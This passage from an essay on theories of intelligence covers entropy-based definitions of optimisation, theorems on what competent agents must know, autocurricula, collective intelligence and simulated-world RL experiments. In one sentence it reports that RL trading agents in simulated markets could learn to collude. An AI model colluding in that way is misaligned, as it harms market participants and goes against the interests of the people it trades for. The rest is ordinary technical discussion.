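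## Optimisation as entropy reduction

In active inference, an agent minimises surprise. Researchers in agent foundations, who look for a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, use entropy differently, to describe how the world changes as seen from outside the agent. On this view, an optimiser is anything that reliably moves the world from many possible starting states into a few end states.

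### From many states to few

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. His example is a sealed chamber containing builders, timber, food and a blueprint. Very few arrangements of the timber are houses, but the builders produce one, and if somebody knocks down a wall, they rebuild it. A satellite is not an optimising system in this sense, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit.

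The drop in entropy measures how much the possibilities have narrowed. If the timber is equally likely to start in any of 1,024 arrangements, its entropy is 10 bits. If the builders always finish with one of four equally likely versions of the house, the entropy falls by 8 bits, to 2. This doesn't violate the second law of thermodynamics, because the builders use up food and give off heat, which raises the entropy of the rest of the chamber.

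RL starts by separating the agent from its environment, but Flint's definition applies to the whole system. A tree counts as an optimising system because it grows back after losing a branch, even though no single part of it does the optimising.

The definition also covers a ball in a valley. If the ball could start in any of 1,024 places and always rolls to the bottom, its position loses 10 bits of entropy, more than the builders removed, but nobody would call the ball intelligent. Flint accepts that the ball is a weak optimising system and holds that it differs from stronger ones in degree. A barrier on the slope would stop the ball, but a robot trying to get it to the bottom could lift it over. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also make it push the ball uphill, whereas no comparably small change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else.

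The number of bits removed doesn't reflect either of these important differences. Nor does it show whether a system could cope in many valleys without knowing in advance which one it was in, as the Legg–Hutter measure requires. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that researchers still have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

### Utility as description length

Entropy alone can't distinguish a process that always builds a house from one that always produces a heap of ashes, since both are equally predictable. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (2021) accounted for goals by measuring how many bits it takes to describe the world in a code designed around them.

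An efficient code uses short descriptions for common outcomes, as Morse code uses a single dot for the letter e. If a model gives outcome x a probability of q(x), the best code for that model describes x in −log₂ q(x) bits, ignoring rounding. People normally choose q to match the world. Wentworth instead builds q from the agent's utility function u, so that the outcomes it wants most have the shortest descriptions:

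q(x) = 2^(αu(x)) / Z

Here α is any positive number, and Z is the sum of 2^(αu(x)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives the length of each description:

−log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − αu(x)

Now let p(x) be the probability of each outcome if the agent follows a particular plan. The average description length under that plan is:

E[−log₂ q(x)] = log₂ Z − αE[u(x)]

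The agent's plan doesn't affect Z or α, so the plan with the highest expected utility always has the shortest expected description. Adding and subtracting log₂ p(x) then splits that length into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)] = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the outcome, and D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the plan will produce and the model of what the agent wants.

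Suppose a finished house has a utility of 2, a half-built house 1 and a ruin 0. With α = 1, Z is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the three outcomes have probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 under q.

| Plan | Expected utility | Entropy | Divergence | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish the house | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Produce each outcome as often as q does | 1.43 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Finish or ruin it, with equal chances | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.81 |
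| Always ruin it | 0 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The best and worst plans both have zero entropy, so they differ only in their divergence. But an agent that minimised divergence alone would copy q and ruin one house in seven, like the animal in the previous section that chose a shock 10% of the time. Only the sum of entropy and divergence ranks the plans by expected utility.

How the total divides between entropy and divergence depends on how one describes the world. Suppose an agent can settle an outcome by tossing a coin, which has 1 bit of entropy, or by rolling a die, which has 2.58 bits. Wentworth points out that one can pretend both always happen and include both results in the description. The entropy is then 3.58 bits whichever the agent uses, so the two plans differ only in the divergence.

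Some goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, have no best outcome. The sum Z is then infinite, and so is every description length. Wentworth therefore uses only the differences between description lengths, which remain finite.

A commenter on Wentworth's post, localdeity, objected that shrinking the set of possible states is a poor measure of achievement. Typing 100 chosen digits picks one of 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or 332 bits. Making one's net worth exactly $1 trillion is far harder, but if it could have been any whole number of dollars up to that, this picks one of only about 10¹² possibilities, or 40 bits. Wentworth replied that effort matters because people could have used the same money or energy to reduce description lengths elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it means that nobody can tell how hard an achievement was from the bits in one part of the world.

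As another commenter noticed, Wentworth's quantity is the preference term in expected free energy. It is also an exact restatement of expected utility, so no experiment could show that an agent was minimising description length instead of maximising utility. Someone who thinks intelligence is entropy reduction can't use this result against the reward account, because q still encodes the goal, and without q the theory doesn't distinguish building from demolition.

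### What a controller has to know

A more informative result concerns what an optimiser must know. In 2004, the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a limit on how much entropy a controller can remove in one step. Let X be the initial state of the environment, A the controller's action and Y the resulting state. Then:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any controller could remove without responding to the state, whatever the starting probabilities. I(X; A) is the mutual information between state and action, which is the average amount that learning the action would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the state. Each bit of entropy a controller removes beyond ΔH_blind requires at least one bit of information about the environment.

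A lamp has a switch that reverses its state. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, its entropy is 1 bit.

- A blind controller removes 0 bits. Whether it flips the switch always, never or at random, the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off.
- A controller with a perfect sensor has 1 bit of information. It flips the switch only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off and its entropy falls to 0.
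- A controller whose sensor is right 90% of the time leaves the lamp off 90% of the time. The remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so it has removed 0.53, which is exactly the information its sensor provides.

If the lamp has an "off" button instead of a switch, a blind controller can press it every time and remove the whole bit. Under the theorem's limit, removing that bit is then no evidence that the controller knows anything. The same is true of the ball in the valley, because gravity brings it to the bottom anyway. The theorem therefore separates the falling rock from the robot better than a count of bits does, because only entropy reduction beyond what a blind controller could achieve in the same surroundings is evidence of knowledge.

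The information is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose a computer picks one of the 32 possible strings of five binary digits at random, and a player guesses the string. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees none of the digits can remove at most 1 bit of entropy, and only from a more favourable starting distribution than this one. If the player sees the first digit, the theorem allows a reduction of up to 2 bits, but the player can lower the entropy only from 5 bits to 4.85 at best. A player who sees all five digits can still remove nothing, by deliberately guessing wrong.

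The theorem doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones either. A controller that always leaves the lamp on removes as much entropy as one that always leaves it off, even if the person in the room needs it off to sleep.

### How much one reward reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, extended the question from one step of entropy reduction to the maximisation of reward over time. They asked how much an observer would learn about an unknown environment from being told which policy is best in it. For an environment with n states and m actions, the answer is exactly:

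I(environment; optimal policy) = n log₂ m bits

They assumed that the agent sees the state fully and follows a fixed rule, without memory or randomness. The reward depends only on the state and must differ between at least two states. Before learning the policy, the observer considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely, but any prior that is unchanged by relabelling the actions also works. The result holds for discounted rewards, long-run average rewards and total rewards over a finite time. If that time is only one step, every state must have some chance of being the starting state.

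The proof relies on symmetry. There are mⁿ possible policies, because the agent chooses one of m actions in each of n states. Suppose two policies differ only in one state, where the first goes left and the second goes right. For every environment in which the first is best, there is an equally likely one in which left and right have swapped effects in that state and the second is best. The same argument works for any two policies, so all are equally likely to be optimal. Ties have zero probability. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a fraction 1/mⁿ of what they were, which provides log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits of information.

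With three states and two actions, the optimal policy provides 3 bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, it provides about 46 bits. That is little compared with a full description of the second environment, which consists of 100 probability distributions with 19 numbers each. An agent can therefore perform one task perfectly while its behaviour reveals very little about how its environment works.

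The assumption about the prior also matters. If going left were always best in every environment, the optimal policy would provide no information about the environment, however much reward it earned. Real environments share similar regularities. Fire, for example, is worth avoiding almost everywhere. The formula therefore probably overstates how much an observer who already knew these regularities would learn from an animal's behaviour.

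The agent does not need to contain anything like a map either. A table with one action for each state is enough. The information is what an observer could work out from the table if they knew the reward and knew that the policy was optimal for it.

### Why many goals require a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a stronger result for agents that can pursue many goals. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability P that taking a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They assumed that:

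- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and every state can be reached from every other;
- the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random;
- for every goal made up of at most n subgoals in sequence, or of a choice between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

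If n is greater than 1, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.105 when n is 51 and at most 0.053 when n is 201. The behaviour of an agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore encode a more accurate model.

The method is like offering someone a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever releases a nut with probability 0.7. The observer asks the agent to pull the lever ten times, aiming for either "at most r nuts" or "more than r nuts", and to show its choice by its first action. For r = 6, a perfect agent will choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. For r = 7, it will choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. The observer can infer from this switch that the lever works about 70% of the time. Longer series of pulls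 give finer estimates. The agent doesn't have to succeed at every conceivable goal, because the proof uses only n goals of this kind.

Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its first action needs no such model. Even a perfect agent's choices put no limit on what any individual probability could be. The agent may need to know that the left lever is more likely to work than the right, but not whether the left lever works 60% or 90% of the time.

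By Harwood and colleagues' calculation, such an agent can still carry n log₂ m bits about its environment. The two results are consistent because an agent can know which action is better, which is information about its environment, without having a world model that predicts what either action will do.

The same distinction weakens an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970, which many people have taken to show that any good controller must be a model of what it controls. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that a controller that minimises entropy must follow a deterministic policy, and such a policy could take the same action in every state.

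They tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The result is more useful in practice because the method worked even when the assumptions didn't hold, although the environment was tiny.

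The theorem allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is 0.0067, more than six times P itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem without knowing about a predator that appears once in a thousand visits. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, only that one can be reconstructed from its policy.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the agent may now choose at random and see only part of the state. If it chooses at random, δ must be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, even if it knows nothing about the lever. Below this limit, the error still shrinks to zero as goals get longer.

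### What this means for reward

Supporters of "reward is enough" can fairly cite these theorems. An agent that succeeds at enough different tasks must already have a world model in its policy, even if nobody rewarded it for building one. This fits Silver and colleagues' expectation that abilities emerge because an agent needs them. Richens and colleagues go further and suggest that simple navigation tasks for a single agent could account for abilities that other theories attribute to social life. But a world model only makes those abilities possible, and an agent that has one might still be unable to use it to work out, say, what another animal intends.

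Someone who thinks the environment explains intelligence can cite the same results. The agent must contain a model of its surroundings, and that model would be the same whether the agent's goals concerned nuts or pebbles. In the calculation by Harwood and colleagues, the number of bits depends on the states and actions, not on which reward the agent pursues.

The environmental reading has another advantage, because the strong theorem requires many goals. With one reward, the guarantee is only n log₂ m bits. Silver and colleagues would reply that a single reward in a rich world creates many subgoals, as it does for the pebble collector. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover that case, and the subgoals would come from the world rather than the reward.

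The theorems assume an agent that already succeeds and show what its policy must contain, so neither side can use them to explain how an agent becomes competent. An agent facing the combination lock, where reward gives almost no guidance, might never become competent.

This also limits what engineers can conclude from the result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that general agents need world models, and uses it to support training language models to predict how an environment will respond. Such training may well help, but if any sufficiently general agent acquires a model anyway, the theorem alone can't show that engineers should train one separately.

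### Which structure is useful?

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, tries to separate intelligence from the order found in crystals and hurricanes. He counts only the information in a system's internal state that helps to predict or control what matters to its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations already provide. He then divides the amount of this information the system gains by the energy it dissipates while learning. In his toy example, one bit determines which action keeps an agent alive and another is irrelevant. An agent that stores only the first has 1 bit of useful structure, as does one that stores both, while one that stores only the second has 0. This improves on counting entropy because irrelevant order is excluded. But the measure needs a goal as much as Wentworth's does, since somebody has to specify what matters, and Djordjevic accepts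 that physics alone doesn't determine this. The energy figures in the example are theoretical minimums based on an assumed number of memory operations, and nobody has yet solved the problem of measuring useful structure in a real animal or neural network. His most testable prediction is that useful structure will be a better predictor than size or energy use of how well a system adapts to new conditions.

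## The argument that intelligence comes from many interacting agents

Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models assumes an environment whose probabilities don't change. That assumption can fail when the environment contains another agent that learns. If a squirrel steals a rival's nuts, the rival may soon hide them better, and then the squirrel has to learn again. Some researchers think this kind of interaction explains more about intelligence than either reward or the physical surroundings.

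### How a second player creates a game

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with one person placing black stones on a Go board, a grid of 19 by 19 points, to surround as much of it as possible. The best solution is to fill the edge, where 72 stones enclose the other 289 points. Once the player has found this by trial and error, there is nothing left to learn. But if a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones get in the way, and the result is Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

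Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. A lone agent can therefore become only as clever as its environments require. Researchers had responded by building more environments, such as virtual mazes and rough terrain for foraging, but building each one takes about as much work as making a video game. Leibo and colleagues call this difficulty the "problem problem". Ngo described a similar bottleneck a year later.

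Nature didn't need a designer, because each species is part of the environment of others. Early photosynthesising organisms, for instance, released the oxygen that many later organisms depended on. In the paper, a "challenge" is any change in how well one policy does compared with others, so it can be an opportunity as well as a threat. For example, a way of foraging that failed on the crowded mainland may work for an animal that reaches an uninhabited island. An autocurriculum is a sequence of such challenges that adapting agents create for one another.

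An autocurriculum can make an agent explore without deciding to. Suppose a fox catches a rabbit on eight tries in ten by waiting at a burrow and on three in ten by stalking, so it always waits. When the rabbits learn to use another exit, waiting works only two times in ten, so the fox starts stalking and gets better at it. The fox always chose the method that looked best, and it switched to stalking only because the rabbits changed their behavior. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

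The fox also has to learn how to stalk. A strategy may be simple to state, but carrying it out takes a long series of small movements. When a rival changes strategy, an agent may have to learn a new series. An autocurriculum can therefore teach skills such as motor control, even when agents have only a few strategies to choose from.

The Go example somewhat understates what a lone agent can learn, because the solitary version is such an easy game. A person could study mathematics alone for a lifetime without running out of problems. A second player helps more distinctively by being about as good as the first. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. If its only opponent had been a master, it would have lost almost every game at the start and learned very little, much like the agent with the combination lock. If it won one game in 10,000, the result of each game would have an entropy of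 about 0.0015 bits, compared with 1 bit against an equal opponent.

AlphaZero is the main evidence for "reward is enough", but it is just as much an example of an autocurriculum. A researcher could separate the two explanations by training the same program with the same reward against a fixed opponent and measuring how much less it learned.

### Challenges from rivals and from within a group

In Go, the challenge comes from a rival, but challenges can also come from within a group whose members have conflicting interests. An animal's body works well because its cells cooperate, but a cancer cell multiplies at the expense of the rest. In an insect colony, a few workers may lay their own eggs instead of helping the queen.

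Suppose ten villagers share a fishery. An extra day's fishing earns a villager 10 but reduces the village's future catches by 20, a loss of 2 for each villager. The villager who goes out therefore gains 8, whatever the others do. If all ten go out, each earns 10 and loses 20. If only one villager stays home, that villager gives up 8 and doesn't save the fishery.

A fine of 9 would solve the problem, because going out would then leave a villager 1 worse off overall. Leibo and colleagues call such rules institutions and treat them as innovations by the group. But somebody has to watch the lake, and every villager would rather somebody else did it. If the village hires a guard, it then has to make sure the guard doesn't take bribes. The paper suggests that solving one social dilemma generally creates another, so groups would face a sequence of problems that grow in scope. It leaves open whether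 anyone can state this precisely enough to prove it.

Competition between groups can also favour cooperation within them. A colony whose workers mostly help the queen will tend to do better than a neighbouring colony whose workers don't.

### When the challenges go round in circles

An autocurriculum doesn't always produce overall improvement. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program starts by always playing rock, and each new version learns only to beat the previous one. The second version always plays paper, the third always plays scissors, and the fourth always plays rock, so it is identical to the first.

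Self-play systems therefore keep old opponents. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called policy-space response oracles, which stores every strategy learned so far, computes a Nash equilibrium among them, and trains the next strategy against that equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

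The method starts with rock and adds paper. Between rock and paper, paper is always the better choice, so the equilibrium is paper and the method adds scissors. With all three available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and every reply earns 0 on average. The cycle has stopped because a new version now has to do well against much earlier versions as well as the one just before it.

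Learning has stopped too, because there is nothing more to learn in rock-paper-scissors. Playing against old opponents prevents a cycle but doesn't create new problems to solve. Leibo and colleagues expect an autocurriculum to settle at an equilibrium in games with few strategies, whereas Go and chess have so many strategies that self-play keeps finding new ones. Forgetting some strategies is even useful in those games. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that also learned by self-play, rediscovered several standard sequences that human players use, then dropped some of them for better ones.

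Interaction between agents depends on a rich environment as much as reward does. Two agents in a bare room with ten pebbles could compete to grab them first, but they would soon be about as fast as they could get. Malthusian reinforcement learning tries to keep up the pressure to improve by letting successful groups of agents grow.

Autocurricula occur among many animals, so they can't by themselves explain why people are unusual. Leibo and colleagues suggest that human culture serves the same function as the stored opponents. People copy useful innovations, which lets the population grow, and a larger population competes harder and forgets less. For example, if each master of a craft independently has a 10% chance of dying without a pupil, a village's chance of losing the craft is 10% with one master but only 0.1% with three.

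The paper describes a second loop, in which groups punished aggressive members, people became more tolerant over many generations, and better communication then made rules easier to enforce. Both loops are plausible, but the paper presents them as hypotheses about human history and leaves open how researchers could reproduce them in a computer. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) develops the idea as a way to keep producing new data when language models need more than people can write. It acknowledges that each mechanism alone has had only partial success in producing innovations that build on one another.

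### Other agents as part of the environment

Silver and colleagues reply that, from the point of view of one agent, the others are part of its environment. Their definition allows this because the environment's response can depend on the whole history. That covers a rival that changes its behaviour after losing, just as it covers a jammed door that opens only on the tenth push. If an environment contains agents that can be bluffed, an agent that maximises reward will learn to bluff. If it can't tell in advance which opponent it will meet, it will choose behaviour that works against all of them.

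"Reward is enough" adds that maximising reward can beat playing the equilibrium. Suppose an opponent in rock paper scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the equilibrium strategy averages 0 against any opponent, so it is safe but gains nothing from this one's overuse of rock. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.25 per round.

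If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper player loses every round. But an agent that maximises reward over the long run would account for this risk and might go back to playing unpredictably. So Silver and colleagues are right that the RL problem includes social life and needs no separate goal for social intelligence.

### What one agent's reward leaves out

Treating the other agents as part of the environment doesn't explain how they came to behave as they do. Suppose two equally matched copies of a program learn Go by playing each other. One wins whatever the other loses, so their average reward is 0 on the first day and still 0 when both play better than any human. Reward drives every improvement, but an observer couldn't detect the improvement from the amount of reward. Explaining why certain openings appeared in a certain order requires following both learners, because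 each was responding to the other.

Reward may also not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Suppose two hunters can catch a deer together, which is worth 4 to each, or each can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. A hunter who goes after a deer alone gets 0. If both hunt deer, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both hunt hares, so both outcomes are equilibria.

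Silver and colleagues point out that the best achievable reward for a single agent is unique, whereas a game can have several equilibrium values. A hunter does have a unique best achievable reward once the other hunter's behaviour is fixed. If the other hunts deer half the time, hunting deer is worth 2 on average and hunting hares is better. Hunting deer is better only if the other hunter does so more than 75% of the time. But the other hunter faces the same decision, so the rewards alone don't determine whether the pair end up with deer or hares.

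How trained agents behave can depend heavily on how they are able to interact. Dou (2025) simulated markets in which several informed traders each learned to trade using RL, and found that they could end up colluding. Yet Gemp and colleagues report that independent RL agents in simple models of economic competition failed to discover alliances that would have benefited them. The agents found these alliances once they could make contracts with one another, which gave them a new way to pursue their own rewards together.

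Some abilities belong to a group. A village can keep its lake stocked for generations, which no villager could do alone. Reward can explain why each villager obeys the fishing rule once it exists. But the villagers' wants don't by themselves explain the rule, because villagers with the same wants in the next valley may have no such rule and may have run out of fish. A defender of the reward account could instead treat the whole village as an agent with its own reward. But villagers may disagree about what that reward should be, and majority votes may not give a consistent ranking, since majorities can prefer option A to B, B to C and C to A.

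None of this refutes "reward is enough", which is a claim about the abilities of an agent in its environment. Leibo and colleagues don't describe any individual ability that arose without serving reward or reproduction, and the RL agents they discuss learn from reward.

It is a large addition, though. Silver and colleagues defend their focus on reward by observing that a human brain acquires sophisticated abilities in any culture. But every culture contains people who teach, trade and compete, so the observation doesn't show how a brain would develop without them. Hunger is also much the same in people and squirrels, so to explain why only people build granaries, we need to know about their brains, their bodies and their history with one another.

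### Is intelligence inherently social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go much further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, writing that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". They expect more powerful AI to consist of societies of people and machines, and reject the common picture of a future "singularity" in which one artificial mind improves itself until it far surpasses everyone.

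Evans and colleagues argue mainly from history. They think each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds, without any upgrade to individual brains, and they cite the link between primate intelligence and group size. Language let knowledge build up over generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then created institutions that could coordinate people for longer than any of them lived. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy as a whole, but the accounting system, they say, was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

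The system could do something the scribe couldn't, but whether that made it more intelligent depends on the definition. If intelligence is the ability to do well in many environments, the scribe was arguably more intelligent, because he could also cook a meal, comfort a child and look for other work if the city fell. It is more convincing to say that a modern state or university is more intelligent than its members, because it can handle a far wider range of problems than any one of them.

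The history also doesn't show that individual brains were unimportant. Squirrels have long lived in cities without learning to read, so living among people who read isn't enough without a suitable brain. Writing and law may have spread without any change to the brain, since people everywhere can learn them, but language may have required changes to the brain before people could learn it.

Evans and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. Language models learn from what people have written, so they inherit knowledge that societies built up. Evans and colleagues also describe "societies of thought", in which a reasoning model works through a problem as a debate among several voices. But they report that these debates became more common when RL rewarded models only for accuracy. If so, a social way of reasoning arose because it helped models earn a simple reward, as Silver and colleagues would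 predict.

Petter Holme, who admires Evans's work but finds the argument hollow, soon replied to the essay. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), he objects that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, citing the diminishing returns of academic science. If the two tendencies now roughly cancel out, a society of AI agents might not get much further than people have. Holme doesn't claim to know whether they do. He would rather researchers found out first and stopped relying on analogies with human society, which AI agents may come to resemble less and less.

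A group that votes can be more or less accurate than its members. Suppose eleven agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 75% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time. If all eleven are copies that make the same mistakes, the majority will be right as often as a single agent.

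The case of identical copies matters for AI because many agents today run on the same model. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat groups of agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Leibo and Graepel co-wrote both this paper and the autocurriculum paper. The paper argues that human organisations gain from working in parallel and from combining different specialists. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. But present-day groups of AI agents often gain only from working in parallel, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far copies of one model can gain from their differences. This position is more cautious than the 2026 essay's, and the evidence supports it better.

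The essay also gives Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of an agent society. The example is doubtful because people pretending to be agents may have produced some of the activity on such sites. *Autoreflection* (2026) raises that possibility, but also cites an analysis of Moltbook that found tens of thousands of agents were really active there, despite the spectacle.

### Reward in a market

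Peter Cotton, a data scientist at an investment firm, agrees that intelligence can be collective but thinks reward can organise it. In *Reward is Enough for Collective Artificial Intelligence*, an essay first published in 2021, Cotton (2023) notes that Silver and colleagues' argument seems to need very powerful RL agents. He considers it more feasible to use rewards to connect fairly simple algorithms contributed by many people.

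When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise without needing to know why. Cotton (2019), in *Self Organizing Supply Chains for Micro-Prediction*, proposed a market for predictions modelled on this price system. Small programs would buy and sell forecasts automatically. Prices can coordinate people only if trading is cheap, so he designed the system to have almost no trading costs.

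In a talk at MIT, Cotton described a working version in which hundreds of programs predict live data, such as the speed of traffic in the Bronx 15 minutes later. The reward works like a lottery whose winners share the pot. Suppose the programs together have put 20% of their money on a traffic jam, but the true chance is 40%. A newcomer with a small stake puts 40% of it on a jam and 60% on clear roads. If the whole pot goes to the winners, the newcomer's money doubles when there is a jam and falls to three-quarters when there isn't. Its average growth is:

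0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) = 0.15 bits per round

That is about 11% a round over the long run. This rate comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the crowd's. As the newcomer gets richer, its bets make up more of the total, so the crowd's estimate moves towards 40% and its advantage shrinks. The group's forecast improves even though each program bets only for its own profit.

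Cotton tried an early version inside a large firm, where about 300 employees entered programs to predict how many bonds would trade. The winner was a junior employee in Mumbai who had a year's experience and worked on something unrelated. Some programs also began getting predictions of their own errors from other programs, which nobody had planned. The trial is good evidence that a simple reward can be used to find and combine scattered skills, but not that reward created those skills, because people had written the programs.

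Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* calls a market "a weighing machine, not a thinking machine". A market can compare the offers people make, but somebody still has to think of them. Much of that thinking happens inside firms, which mostly run on plans and orders instead of internal markets.

Gwern also doubts that institutions improve much through selection, because they copy themselves badly. A successful firm that starts a new company usually can't reproduce whatever made it successful. He expects traditional practices to be good only where people get regular, clear results. Farmers see a harvest every year, and traditional farming became fairly effective. Patients often recover or die whatever the healer does, and most traditional medicine didn't work. People can check Cotton's traffic forecasts within minutes but may not know for decades whether a legal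 code works.

This is a stronger objection to the Sumerian example than to Leibo and colleagues' account of culture. Their account depends on people copying individual techniques, which is much easier than copying a whole institution. Gwern accepts that this happens, since ordinary school pupils now learn calculus that was once reserved for the most skilled mathematicians.

He also explains why a group can't rely on its overall reward alone. If a firm learned only from whether it went bankrupt, it would get one bit of feedback on millions of decisions, which is even less help than the combination lock gives. Bankruptcy can remove firms that make bad decisions, but people inside a firm need faster ways to learn which decisions are good.

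## Experiments in simulated worlds

A researcher can rerun a simulated world with one thing changed, which is impossible with the history of a firm or a species. This lets the researcher test whether a skill depends on the reward, the surroundings or the other agents. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2011 to 2021. Leading laboratories now apply RL largely to language models, so much of this work is outdated as engineering. It still bears directly on the four accounts, because most of these agents started with no knowledge and had no human text to learn from.

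### The same reward on harder ground

Engineers who want a simulated body to walk have usually designed its reward with great care. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) kept the reward simple and varied the ground instead. Silver co-wrote the paper four years before "Reward is enough".

They trained a two-legged walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid. They rewarded each body mainly for forward speed, with a small penalty for effort and a few terms for staying upright or near the middle of the track. Each body's reward was the same on every terrain. The courses contained hurdles, gaps, walls or platforms, and the computer generated a new course for each attempt.

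The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The four-legged body learned to turn left and right around walls, although it earned reward only for going forward. It also learned which obstacles it could climb and which it had to go around.

Walkers also improved faster on courses where the hurdles gradually got taller than on courses that mixed tall and low ones. A walker can learn to clear hurdles only if it sometimes clears one by accident, and it almost never clears a tall one that way. When Heess and colleagues changed the friction, the slope or the strength of the joints, bodies trained on hurdles coped better in some tests than bodies trained on flat ground.

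This is good evidence that one reward can produce more skills in a richer world, as both "Reward is enough" and Simon's ant would lead us to expect. It doesn't test the claim in the pebble example, that different rewards in the same world produce much the same abilities, because each body's reward never changed. The agents also had help. They received the height of the ground ahead as a list of numbers, so they didn't have to learn to see, and a network with separate parts for the body and the terrain learned much faster than a plain one. The humanoid's results varied a lot between runs and were sensitive to details of the reward. Heess and colleagues don't claim that varied surroundings are sufficient.

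*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a far larger set of challenges that DeepMind built later. An XLand task combines a three-dimensional landscape, a goal for each player and the policies of the other players. The goals are built from simple facts, such as "near the purple sphere" or "holding a cube", joined by "and" and "or". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen. At each step, a player receives a reward of 1 if its goal is met and 0 otherwise.

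Stooke and colleagues trained an agent on 700,000 different games. It then did well at Capture the Flag, Hide and Seek and Tag, which they had kept out of its training. It also earned some reward in every test level that a person could solve, though this only required meeting the goal for a single step. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task could drastically improve its performance, while an agent that started from scratch often failed completely.

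To produce this agent with RL, Stooke and colleagues had to keep changing the tasks to suit what the agents could currently do, rather than use a fixed mixture, and each new generation of agents learned partly by imitating the one before. The result supports Ngo's point that an environment can reward an ability without making that ability easy to learn. XLand is weaker evidence that a single simple reward is enough than it may appear, because the agent was shown a different goal in each game. It is better evidence for training on many goals, the condition under which Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's policy must contain a world model.

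### The same world with other agents in it

XLand's games included other players, so its results can't be credited to physical variety alone. An earlier OpenAI experiment, reported in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), relied on competition to supply the challenges. One to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in a space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if none of them was visible and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game. Neither side earned anything for touching a box or a ramp.

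| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
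| Afterwards | Hiders lock every box before they build |

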